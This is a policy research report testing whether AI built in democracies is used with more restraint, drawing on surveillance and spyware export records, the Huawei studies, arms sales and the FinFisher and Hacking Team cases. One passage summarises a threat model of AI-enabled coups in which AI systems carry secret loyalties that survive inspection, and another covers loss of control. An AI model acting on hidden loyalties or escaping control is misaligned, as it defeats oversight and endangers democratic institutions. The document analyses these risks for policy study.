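# Does development in a democracy constrain how powerful AI is used abroad and at home?

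## The claim and how it can be tested

Many people in AI companies and Western governments believe that powerful AI is safer when democracies build it. They reason that if some country is going to have the strongest systems, it should be one whose voters can remove its leaders. They also point out that a company in a democracy answers to courts, legislators and a free press, and usually publishes rules of its own. These constraints ought to limit what its customers, including its own government, do with its products.

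The claim that development in a democracy restrains how powerful AI is used can be tested against the record of surveillance technology sales. For about two decades, firms in the United States, Israel, Italy, Germany, France and other democracies have sold governments equipment for monitoring people through their phones, internet connections and faces. Some buyers used it against journalists and political opponents. In this report, the home state is the country whose law governs the developer or exporter of a technology. A repressive user is a state body that uses a tool against journalists, opponents or minorities in breach of human rights law. This definition applies under any form of government, so a democracy can contain repressive users too.

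### The argument for democratic leadership

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the case at greatest length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that autocracies today are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems might not. AI systems could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. A state far enough ahead in AI could overpower other states, and its lead might keep growing because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei therefore wants democracies to gain that lead first. He would deny advanced chips to China and supply AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies.

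A second essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), applies this idea to foreign policy. It proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and defend one another. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and keep legal safeguards at home. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join later if they met these standards.

Neither essay treats development in a democracy as enough to constrain how AI is used. Amodei ranks "democracies competitive in AI" second among the actors he fears, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of AI companies and of non-democratic countries with large data centres. He argues that the safeguards that stop an army or spy agency from turning on its own population can fail when AI lets a handful of people run it, and that some of those safeguards are already eroding. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for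 defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His support for democracies leading in AI is conditional, since he also wants new law to bind them while they lead.

Companies often use looser language. OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and gives their citizens a customised ChatGPT. OpenAI defines "democratic AI" by a standard of conduct: it must protect long-standing democratic principles, and one example is "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". In a companion paper on security, OpenAI refers to "U.S.-built democratic AI", which adds a place of origin. AI built in the United States may meet the standard of conduct, but nothing in the definition guarantees that it will.

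The emphasis in US government papers has shifted. Biden (2024), in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, warned that losing America's technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", and told agencies to protect civil liberties in their own use of AI. His administration relied on export controls for advanced chips. The Trump administration prefers to promote American AI abroad, a change that CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, anticipated from the deals the administration announced with Gulf states. Trump's strategy, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), would export the full range of American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Deals must meet American security requirements, but the passage sets no condition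 on how a buyer treats its own people.

The concern still appears in official writing. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to counter "the surveillance state and authoritarian technologies that monitor and repress citizens". But the US appears to judge its partners by their loyalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reported on a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Much of the dispute is about the difference between being an ally and being a democracy.

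### The argument against

Critics first question the choice of allies. OpenAI's first foreign partner under its new programme was the United Arab Emirates, where it is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* notes that the US State Department classes the country as authoritarian, and that its government already uses facial recognition and monitors its critics. People working on the project describe training data that leaves out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. Human rights belong to people, but OpenAI's contract is with a government. As Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Preamble, "You can't conflate governments and humans".

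Defenders of the sale have a serious reply, which is that the UAE will get AI from somewhere. An American supplier needs American approval and may keep some power to cut the customer off, while a Chinese supplier would ask for nothing on behalf of dissidents. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) finds the same view in the Action Plan, that either the United States or China will provide AI services. But this reasoning would justify almost any sale. If a rival is always ready to sell, refusing never helps, and the United States won't use its power to cut the customer off, because the customer could turn to the rival.

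Amodei's ranking also has a weakness here. He places non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and names the danger that they might seize the machines. The surveillance trade suggests a more ordinary route, in which the government uses the service as a paying customer.

The second line of attack concerns democracies as users. Amodei grants most of it. He observes that the US government could probably record all public conversations without breaching the constitution, and that only the labour of sorting them made this useless until now. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar went further in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research group Forethought. Their worry is that a small group, perhaps a head of government or the leaders of an AI company, could seize power even in an established democracy, because AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation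 a coup has always needed. They discuss AI systems built to be loyal to one person, secret loyalties that survive inspection, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. On this view a democracy's lead in AI could be the thing that ends the democracy. Critics of Anthropic make a more everyday version of the point: The Decoder notes their complaints about the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps US immigration authorities to track migrants. (Anthropic has also refused its own government some uses.)

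Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejects the coalition strategy on different grounds. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) replies to an earlier Amodei essay that urged democracies to gain an advantage by "scaling quickly". Tegmark argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expects even the winner to lose control to the AI, because nobody yet knows how to control a system that matches humans at essentially every cognitive task. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, adopt binding safety standards that permit only controllable "tool AI".

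If Tegmark is right that no user will be in charge of powerful AI, it makes no difference how well democratic institutions restrain its users. He and Amodei disagree mainly about which danger is larger, loss of control or permanent AI-backed autocracy. The history of spyware cannot settle that disagreement, but it is relevant to the first two objections, which both assume that people will control the tools.

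### Prediction and restraint

The claim that democratic development constrains use may be predictive or causal. On the predictive reading, knowing a tool's home state helps an observer predict who will use it and how. On the causal reading, something in the home state restrained the user more than if the same tool had been made elsewhere.

A country's customer list does not reliably show whether its laws or company policies constrain sales. A democracy might sell mainly to other democracies because they are its neighbours and military partners. Its list would then look good, and the seller's home state would be a good predictor of who buys, even if no law or company policy had ever stopped a sale. In another country, the licensing office might refuse many bad buyers and the list could still look bad, because refused buyers do not appear on it and the governments most eager to import may be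 the ones with the most to hide.

Suppose ten repressive agencies try to buy a tool from firms in country A, and A's government blocks four of the sales. If the four blocked agencies then buy an equivalent tool from country B, A has restrained its own firms in 40 percent of cases but hasn't protected anyone. If B's version is worse or arrives two years later, A has reduced or delayed some of the harm. That effect on harm is what matters for AI policy, and it is also the hardest to observe.

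Nobody can test the claim with a controlled experiment, so the evidence has to come from rough comparisons of how one buyer deals with sellers under different laws, how one firm behaves before and after its home state changes a rule, or what one agency does after a refusal. Known abuses are a skewed sample. They mostly come to light through leaked documents, forensic work on victims' phones and court filings, all of which expose firms in open societies more easily than firms in closed ones. A long list of scandals about Israeli or Italian spyware is therefore poor evidence that Chinese products do less harm. It may even count in favour of the democracies, provided that exposure has consequences.

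The same distinction applies at home. A democratic government may refrain from searching its opponents' phones because its current leaders do not want to or because a judge would stop it, but only the legal constraint outlasts a change of leaders.

### The surveillance tools and their likeness to AI models

The record covers five main kinds of tool. Commercial spyware, which is sold to governments, secretly takes over a phone or computer to read its contents. The best known is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Spyware gets in through flaws in the phone's software, and because phone makers keep repairing those flaws, customers depend on the supplier for new ones. Telecom interception systems copy calls and traffic inside a phone or internet provider's network, and many countries require providers to have them for police work under warrant. Internet filtering equipment inspects traffic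 as it passes and blocks or slows chosen sites. Companies also use it to protect their own networks. Phone forensics kits copy the contents of a device that the police already hold. Facial recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers and searches for near matches in a database, which generally belongs to the customer.

A general-purpose AI model is technically closest to facial recognition, since both are trained models. In its uses it is closer to filtering equipment, because an honest seller may not know what the buyer intends. An agency that buys Pegasus wants to get into phones, whereas a ministry that buys access to a chatbot may want help with tax letters or a ranking of dissidents by influence. The model also complements the older tools. Interception produces far more speech than any agency has the staff to listen to, and in Amodei's example of the recorded street conversations,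 AI removes that limit.

The customer's dependence on the maker varies too. Developers mostly offer their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, through hosted access. The model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the host can monitor its use and cut off access. This resembles spyware that needs constant resupply, except that the AI developer may be able to see much more of what the customer does. With open weights, by contrast, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone can run and alter the model without the developer's help, much as a police force can keep using an old forensics kit after the subscription lapses.

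### How researchers score regimes

To test whether democracies sell differently, researchers need a measure of regime type, which is where a country falls between autocracy and full democracy. Polity, for decades a standard source in political science, rates how a country chooses its chief executive, what checks the executive faces and how open political competition is. It gives up to ten points for democratic features and up to ten for autocratic ones, then subtracts the autocratic total from the democratic total. Scores run from −10 to +10. By convention, a country at +6 or above is a democracy and one at −6 or below is an autocracy.

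Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country detailed questions and uses a statistical model to correct for differences in how strictly they rate. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, suffrage, and freedom of association and expression. Its liberal democracy index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and parliament place on the executive. V-Dem also sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies.

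A study that counts sales by democracies to autocracies may get different results depending on the democracy scale, cut-off and year it uses. Polity's last full dataset, which ends in 2018, gives India a 9, well inside the democratic range, while V-Dem's 2021 report reclassified India as an electoral autocracy. V-Dem's 2024 report moved Israel, one of the main countries where spyware firms are based, from liberal to electoral democracy.

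The test can also be circular. V-Dem asks its experts about harassment of journalists, so a government that hacks reporters' phones may get a lower score for doing so, and a correlation between low scores and spyware abuse would then partly come from counting the same abuse twice. It helps to use scores from before the purchase and to define the repressive user by conduct. Neither scale measures what a country lets its firms sell abroad, so a high score for the home state is not evidence that it restrains those sales.

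### Where restraint can enter

A home state or a developer has four chances to limit how a product is used. Before any sale, the developer can decline to build the product or can check who is asking for it. At the sale, the state can withhold an export licence, its permission to send a controlled item to a named country or customer, and the developer can write limits into the contract. During use, the developer can stop updates or close an account, sometimes because its government orders it to. After harm, governments can blacklist the developer, prosecutors can charge its managers and victims can sue.

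Each of these requires different information. The first two rely on forecasts and the buyer's promises. The third requires someone to see what the buyer is doing, and the fourth requires victims to find out that they were targeted, which spyware is designed to prevent.

Hosted AI changes the third chance most. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) recounts how US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. No home state could have done that to interception equipment already installed in foreign telephone exchanges. Whether a government would use this power to protect another country's dissidents is a separate question. The power does not extend to open-weight models. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* offers such models to governments through OpenAI for Countries, in the same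 language of "democratic values", but once a ministry has its own copy, neither OpenAI nor the US government can switch it off.

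## Does the seller's country predict the buyer?

Whether the seller's country predicts the buyer depends on the product. Chinese firms sell facial recognition and related AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American firms do not. But most of the autocracies that researchers have identified as buyers of spyware or phone forensics kits bought from firms tied to Israel, a democracy.

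### Trade in surveillance AI

The most thorough study of the AI trade is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They collected deals made between 2008 and 2021, starting with the 1,300 sources that Feldstein gathered for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). A program extracted the seller, buyer, year and company from each source, and research assistants checked the results, which left 313 real deals. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in those sources, another 15,351 documents, and finally ran the same search on 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database.

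The full dataset contains 1,636 deals from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Limiting the analysis to the 100 largest economies left 1,488 deals, of which China accounted for 238 and the United States for 211. The program had missed two deals in the 206 rejected documents about Google that were checked by hand.

"Surveillance AI" is a loose category here. It includes sales to private companies, because governments often buy through local contractors. Examples range from a Huawei "safe city" system in Laos, which sends street-camera footage to a police command centre, to security equipment that the German firm Bosch supplied for a bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

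Counting deals alone would mislead, because rich democracies buy more technology of every kind. So the authors compare surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, using 16 customs categories that cover fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. For each exporter separately, they estimate this equation:

trade(j,s) = β0 + β1·W(j) + β2·AI(s) + β3·W(j)·AI(s) + controls(j) + error(j,s)

Here trade(j,s) is 1 if the exporter sold technology s to country j, and 0 otherwise. W(j) is 1 if the country scores below 7 on Polity. The paper calls this group "autocracies and weak democracies", and it includes countries at exactly 6, which most researchers count as democracies. AI(s) is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for the other technologies. The controls include the size of the buyer's economy and the buyer's distance from the seller.

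The key term is β3. Suppose China sells robots to 90 percent of mature democracies and 90 percent of lower-scoring countries, but sells surveillance AI to 40 percent of mature democracies and 62 percent of lower-scoring countries. The gap is 22 percentage points for AI and zero for robots, so β3 would be 0.22.

The estimate for China is almost exactly that, at 0.222 with a standard error of 0.103. The estimate for the United States is −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, so China's bias could be anywhere from 2 to 42 percentage points. The American range is −17 to +14, which is consistent with no bias or a moderate one in either direction. Because the two ranges overlap, the separate estimates don't establish that the countries differ. A further regression pools both exporters to test this directly, and estimates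 the difference at 0.324 with a standard error of 0.103, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The raw numbers point the same way. The authors give the average number of deals for 48 strong democracies and for 52 lower-scoring countries. Multiplying the averages by the number of countries gives approximate totals:

| | China | United States | All other exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per strong democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
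| Deals per lower-scoring country | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Implied total deals | 191 | 157 | 968 |
| Share going to lower-scoring countries | 60% | 27% | 30% |

These totals don't match the 238 Chinese and 211 American deals in the paper's text, and rounding could explain a difference of only about five deals for each country. A 60 percent share also doesn't fit the paper's description of Chinese deals as "nearly equally split" between the two groups. If all the missing Chinese deals went to strong democracies, the share would fall to 48 percent, which does fit. In the earlier version of the paper, published under the same title (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the shares were 45 percent for China and 23 percent for the United States.

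Despite the discrepancy, China's share is higher than America's. Depending on where the missing deals went, China's would lie between 48 and 68 percent and America's between 20 and 45. This supports the predictive reading of the claim, because an observer can learn something about a buyer of surveillance AI from the seller's country.

### What could explain the difference

American companies' own policies against such sales don't explain why US firms tilted towards democracies in the early years. Three of the 23 American firms in the data have such policies: IBM's depends on the buyer's regime type, Microsoft's covers police departments and Google's covers all governments. Microsoft's came first, in 2018. If these policies had produced the American pattern, US firms should have had more autocratic customers before 2018, but they had fewer. For deals up to 2017, Beraja and colleagues estimate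 an American coefficient of −0.230 (standard error 0.104), a clear tilt towards mature democracies that disappears once they add the later deals.

The Chinese coefficient for the early period is 0.166 (0.099). The appendix gives identical Chinese results for a different set of deals, those from Feldstein's sources alone, so one of the two tables may contain a copying error.

Another possible explanation is the Chinese government's own demand for the technology. In earlier work, the same economists found that Chinese police forces bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and that firms with police contracts gained access to government data such as street camera footage. Those firms then became more likely to export. If this is the main explanation, the seller's home government matters because it shapes which products exist, whether or not it blocks any sales. Accounting for Chinese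 foreign aid barely changed the economists' estimate.

Poverty is harder to rule out as an explanation. The paper compares regime type with 167 other characteristics of importing countries, one at a time. Countries with above-median income per head were between 17 and 24 points less likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other Chinese technology, depending on the measure of income. That is about as large as the effect of regime type. The main regression controls for the total size of the economy but not for income per head, so some of the apparent link between autocracy and buying Chinese surveillance AI could be due to poor countries choosing cheap equipment.

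Unannounced sales could also bias the results, because the figures for AI come from company announcements and press reports, while those for other technologies come from customs records. If American firms publicise a sale to Canada and keep quiet about one to Egypt, the American coefficient will be too low. The authors reply that firms do announce awkward sales, including an American one to Kuwait. They also repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world without the United States, and got very similar results. This helps to support their finding about China, but the American coefficient could still be too low, and that coefficient matters most for the claim that firms in democracies choose better customers.

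The design therefore supports a prediction and leaves the cause open, because refused buyers are missing from the data.

### The spyware inventory

The pattern is very different for spyware. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Kot (2023) listed every government they could find that had bought commercial spyware or phone forensics kits between 2011 and 2023. Of the 74 they found, 44 were closed or electoral autocracies and 30 were democracies. Firms based in Israel or connected to it supplied 56 of the 74.

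Autocracies are over-represented among the buyers. V-Dem classified 84 countries as autocracies in 2022, according to figures in Common Dreams, a news site. About half of them appear in the inventory, compared with roughly a third of the 90 or so democracies.

A firm-by-firm count from the appendix's country list shows that 38 of the 44 autocracies and 18 of the 30 democracies had at least one Israeli-linked supplier. These add up to the published total of 56, which isn't broken down by regime type. Autocracies make up 68 percent of these firms' known government customers. The six autocracies without an Israeli-linked supplier were Angola, Gabon, Lebanon, Malaysia, Pakistan and Turkmenistan, and all six had bought from the German firm FinFisher. So every autocracy in the inventory, including China and Russia, had a supplier from a democracy or tied to one.

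Ten of the 56 governments count as customers of firms "connected to Israel" only because they bought from Cytrox, part of a group of companies called Intellexa. A former Israeli military commander founded Intellexa, which has operated from Cyprus and Greece. It is hard to say whether its home state is Israel, Cyprus or Greece, but all three are democracies.

A government can be on the list without having used the technology for repression. Estonia is listed for buying Pegasus, and Argentina for giving its federal security forces tools to open locked phones. Several entries identify only a "likely" government customer, and a single purchase counts as much as ten. The inventory shows that firms in democracies, or closely tied to them, have supplied dozens of autocracies, but like the trade data, it omits buyers who were refused.

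### Why the two records disagree

The simplest reason is that different countries dominate different products. Israel's spyware firms grew out of its military intelligence units, and Feldstein and Kot cite a study that traced 80 percent of the founders of Israel's cyber companies to such units. China's facial recognition firms grew with its police contracts. In both countries the state's own security needs helped build an export industry, though only China is an autocracy. China hardly appears as a spyware exporter. Its best-known entry in the inventory is Meiya Pico, a phone forensics firm with customers in Egypt, the Philippines and Russia.

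The American result is also weak evidence about democracies in general, because the economists mainly compare China with the United States, and the inventory largely covers Israel. Knowing that an American company sells cameras mostly to rich democracies doesn't help predict that an Israeli company will sell phone-hacking tools to interior ministries.

Chinese sales may also be over-represented in records that rely on announcements. A company with a new safe city contract may want to publicise it to other cities, and Feldstein notes that Huawei in particular has reason to advertise its abilities, while other firms keep documents out of the public domain. Spyware firms rarely announce their customers, so the inventory relies on outsiders. Feldstein and Kot's *Mapping the Shadowy World of Spyware and Digital Forensics Sales* (2023) lists sources such as the Citizen Lab, a research group that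 examines hacked phones, along with human rights organisations and major newspapers.

These sources are more likely to reveal some sales than others. The three companies that appear most often in the inventory are NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team. All three were market leaders, but hackers also stole 400 gigabytes of internal files, including customer invoices, from Hacking Team, an Italian firm, in 2015. A rival that kept its files safe would have a shorter list of known customers. Detection also depends on how a government uses the tool. A police force that hacks one drug trafficker is less likely to attract the Citizen Lab's attention than one that hacks forty journalists. This probably inflates the autocracies' share of known buyers.

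The inventory also leaves out tools that states build for themselves. It excludes operations by the US National Security Agency, Israel's Unit 8200 and their Chinese and Russian counterparts because they are secret and hard to study. A government with its own hackers has less need to buy spyware. The absence of Chinese spyware from the market is therefore poor evidence that China hacks less, or that it never shares such tools with friendly governments.

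The studies also classify buyers' regimes differently. The economists, who use Polity, would count a sale to India's police as a sale to a mature democracy, while Feldstein and Kot, who use V-Dem, count it as a sale to an autocracy.

None of these differences makes either result wrong. They do rule out a general statement that technology from democracies goes to democracies.

### Who adopts AI surveillance

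Feldstein concluded that regime type is "a poor predictor" of which countries adopt AI surveillance. The economists, who later used his index to find deals, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict his. Feldstein searched for evidence of the technology in 176 countries and found it in 75, including 51 percent of advanced democracies, 41 percent of electoral autocracies, 41 percent of weaker democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 largest military spenders had the technology.

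The two findings are compatible because Feldstein asked whether a country had the technology at all, while the economists' main result is about where it came from. In a regression covering all exporters, Beraja and colleagues found that lower-scoring countries were 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, leaving a difference of half a point. After allowing for the size of their economies, autocracies and weak democracies are about as likely as mature democracies to buy surveillance AI, but less likely to buy other frontier technologies.

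Feldstein found Chinese surveillance technology in 63 countries and American surveillance technology in 32. Only 75 countries had any, so at least 20 had both. He observes that repressive governments rarely rely on one source. Saudi Arabia, for example, was working with Huawei on safe cities, buying facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE, and hosting Google's cloud servers. When a government buys from several countries, one country's refusal to supply it may remove only a part that it can get elsewhere.

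The index records whether a technology is present, but does not distinguish lawful use from abuse, or a pilot project from a national network. Its results also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. A 2018 report by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries. A year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Sales were growing fast, but a more thorough search may account for part of the rise.

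### Does imported technology increase repression?

A list of buyers does not show what they did with their purchases. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) studies this for Huawei, using records of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. About 90 percent of the money went to communications, which covers ordinary phone networks as well as surveillance equipment.

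Countries that receive Huawei projects tend to be poorer and more populous than those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Carter and Carter instead used generalised synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei. This method uses countries without Huawei projects to estimate how repression was changing over time, fits those changes to each recipient's history before its project, and projects them forward. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and what the government actually did.

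In autocracies, Huawei projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and targeted repression of people for what they wrote online. In democracies the authors found none of these effects. They argue that elected leaders have more reason to use the equipment for growth and public services, and that courts, legislatures and the press can catch those who misuse it. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient. When its president set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices and the unit closed. (The data came from other government bodies, so the case illustrates the institutions more than the equipment.)

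The protection that democracy offers has limits. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary by Stanford's democracy centre, CDDRL, notes that democracies whose leaders have weakened their institutions, such as India under Narendra Modi, seem more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media.

Carter and Carter also studied who gets Huawei's equipment. Excluding Indonesia, by far the largest recipient, almost 70 percent of the value went to autocracies. But the link with regime type disappeared once they accounted for other characteristics of the recipients. Larger populations, lower income per head and existing Chinese aid predicted the transfers. This strengthens the suspicion that poverty also explains part of China's apparent preference for autocracies in facial recognition, although Carter and Carter treat the two products as different cases.

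Of the studies here, the Huawei study has the strongest claim to show cause and effect, but the effect it isolates is Huawei's, not that of China as a home state. Testing whether a democratic supplier would have been safer would require comparing Huawei's customers with similar autocracies that bought from Ericsson or Cisco. In the study, growth in digital infrastructure generally had no effect on repression, which suggests something particular to Huawei. Its engineers in Uganda, for instance, helped security officials intercept an opposition leader's messages. But general growth in infrastructure is a weak stand-in for a rival's equipment. A government already planning a crackdown might also order the network first, in which case the plan would explain both the purchase and the repression. Secret contracts, by contrast, would make the estimated effect too small, because they put some of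 Huawei's customers in the comparison group.

Beraja and colleagues come closer to comparing sellers. They found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation in an autocracy or weak democracy, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The chance did not rise in the years before the unrest. They found no clear pattern like this in imports from the United States, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

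The economists then looked at the quality of elections in 46 of these countries, using an index that covers, for example, whether the opposition could run. Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline, by 0.556 on the index for each standard deviation of imports (standard error 0.209). For American AI the decline was 0.671 (standard error 0.360). The economists don't think the technology caused the decline. They suggest that regimes tightening control both import surveillance tools and damage their elections. Even so, this direct comparison of Chinese and American AI in repressive settings shows no sign that American AI went to governments with better intentions.

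### The longer record of arms exports

If the values of a seller's home country shaped who it sells to, the effect should be visible in arms sales. Democracies have been selling weapons far longer than software, and their governments are directly involved in deciding who can buy them.

Researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, sorted each exporter's customers by whether Freedom House rates them "free", "partly free" or "not free". The customers of the eight largest exporting democracies had nearly the same mix of ratings as the world's 195 states. A disproportionate share of Russia's and China's customers were partly free or not free. Much as with surveillance AI, the autocratic exporters lean towards unfree buyers, while the democracies as a group show little sign of avoiding them.

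American arms sales to autocracies look larger or smaller depending on the measure. The Intercept (2023) reported that the United States sold weapons to at least 57 percent of the world's autocracies in 2022, while President Biden was describing a battle between democracies and autocracies. Common Dreams published the underlying count, which was 48 of 84 autocracies. But 142 countries and territories bought American weapons that year, so autocracies made up only about a third of the buyers. They were also less likely than democracies to buy from the United States. The count of autocracies could be too low, because US records often list the recipient of a commercial sale only as "various".

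Totals like these count fighter jets together with riot gear. *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers*, a study of four major democratic suppliers between 1976 and 2009, therefore separates weapons by type. It assumes that a supplier with strategic interests will sometimes arm an abusive government, but that if it is sincere about human rights, it should withhold the weapons most useful for abuse. Applied to surveillance, this test would allow a democracy to sell an abusive ally air-defence radar but not phone-hacking software. The spyware inventory suggests that Israel and several European countries have repeatedly failed the test, since few products are better suited than spyware to pursuing individual critics.

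Arms sales are no better than camera sales for testing causation. Alliances, old supply relationships and money all affect who buys, and a government may sell to an abusive ally for reasons that would not apply to a private software firm. But there is experimental evidence against one common explanation for weak restraint, that voters don't care. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* (2026) describes four survey experiments with citizens and members of parliament in Britain and Germany. Respondents in every group tended to oppose arms exports to states that violate human rights, even when the benefits were high, and politicians were no more willing than the public to overlook abuses. The researchers find this puzzling because the human rights records of recipient states have little influence on what democratic governments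 export.

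## How tools made in democracies reached repressive users

Surveillance tools made in democracies have reached repressive users by several routes. Some developers sold directly to foreign security agencies, while others sold through resellers or brokers. Some operated through companies in several countries. Large American technology firms also supplied parts and expertise that others built into police systems. The route affects how much a company's home government can learn about a sale and whether any of its laws apply.

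### Direct sales

FinFisher is a set of tools for breaking into computers and phones, and FinSpy is its main spyware program. Until 2013 FinFisher belonged to Gamma Group, a British company with an affiliate in Munich, so it appears as British on some lists and German on others.

Egyptian protesters first brought the FinFisher intrusion tools to public attention. In March 2011, weeks after President Mubarak fell, they entered State Security's Cairo headquarters and found an offer for FinFisher among the files. Mikko (2011) published the document two days later in *Egypt, FinFisher Intrusion Tools and Ethics*, a post on the blog of the security firm F-Secure, but warned that he couldn't confirm its origin. In an internal memo dated 1 January, the Egypt State Security Investigations Service (2011) had recorded a price of €388,604, which included training for four officers and three years of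 technical support.

Other files describe a five-month trial in late 2010 in which the secret police recorded encrypted Skype calls, according to the BBC's *UK firm denies 'cyber-spy' deal with Egypt*. The people they bugged included Sherif Mansour of Freedom House, who had come to help monitor the parliamentary elections. Gamma denied supplying the software, and the files don't establish that Egypt ever bought it. If the files are genuine, the trial alone allowed the agency to spy on an election monitor.

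The evidence about Bahrain is fuller. In the spring of 2012, pro-democracy activists received emails that appeared to come from an Al Jazeera journalist. The attachments looked like photographs but installed spyware. A Bloomberg reporter passed the files to researchers, who infected a test computer with them. Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) reports that the program collected keystrokes, screenshots and Skype calls, and sent them to an internet address owned by Bahrain's main telecoms company. The label "finspyv4.01" appeared in the computer's memory. The program also shared unusual code with another sample, which contacted Gamma's website domain.

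Gamma suggested that such copies might be stolen or left over from demonstrations. That explanation became hard to believe in August 2014, when a hacker released 40 gigabytes of FinFisher's internal files. The Intercept's *Leaked Files* (2014) quotes messages in which Bahraini operators complained to customer service that they were "losing targets daily" because of faults in the software. They were using all 30 of their licences, each of which covered one target at a time. Between 2010 and 2012 they infected 77 computers, including those of human rights lawyers and of Hassan Mushaima, an opposition leader now serving a life sentence.

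The lawyer Mohamed Altajer was another target. On 24 January 2011 he received a disc containing a secretly filmed video of him and his wife having sex, with an instruction to stop defending activists. The logs show that the operators infected his computer the same day. Bahrain's government said none of this evidence linked it to the spyware. In July 2026 it lost its claim to immunity from a British lawsuit brought by two other alleged targets.

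The logs, which were among FinFisher's own files, contained usernames and internet addresses that let outside researchers identify some of the victims. The company's support staff were therefore much better placed than British export officials to see how Bahrain was using the product.

British officials already had a rule that covered FinFisher. EU law required export licences for listed dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military or security uses, and the list included some products that use encryption. In September 2011, six months after the Egyptian papers became public, the British business department told the BBC that FinFisher needed no licence because it did not use encryption. According to the chronology in the High Court's *Privacy International v The Commissioner for HM Revenue & Customs* (2014), Gamma first asked about licensing in June 2012, and on 2 August the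 department replied that FinSpy did use controlled encryption and needed a licence for every destination outside the EU.

Gamma had never applied for one, although FinSpy had been on the market for six years by then, according to Privacy International, the campaign group that brought the case. Citizen Lab had published its analysis, which described the encryption in detail, eight days before the department's reply. The judgment doesn't connect the two events. (The judge heard no evidence from Gamma and took no view on whether it had broken the law.)

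Italy's Hacking Team sold a comparable product called Remote Control System. Its best-documented repressive user is Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency (INSA). Human Rights Watch analyzed the company's leaked emails and found that sales began by 2011 and that contracts were worth $1 million in 2012. In November 2012, Hacking Team congratulated the agency on infecting its first target.

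In December 2013 an attacker tried three times within two hours to infect the devices of journalists at ESAT, an Ethiopian satellite broadcaster run from abroad, with Hacking Team's spyware. The Washington Post covered the case on its front page, and reporters and researchers contacted Hacking Team about it. The company had promised in its published policy to investigate such reports. But Citizen Lab found further attacks on ESAT with the same spyware in November and December 2014.

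Hacking Team (2015) replied to criticism by saying it had suspended Ethiopia in 2014 and ended the relationship in 2015. It also pointed out that leaked emails omit phone calls and meetings. The suspension must either have followed the renewed attacks or failed to prevent them. Wong (2015), a researcher at Human Rights Watch, found no sign of a meaningful investigation in the files, but did find emails showing that the company was seeking new contracts with INSA when hackers broke into its network.

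In March 2014 Privacy International wrote to Italy's export authorities with evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using Hacking Team's product. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the letter asked the authorities to use a catch-all clause. Such a clause lets a state require a licence for an item that is not on any control list if the buyer may use it for a forbidden purpose.

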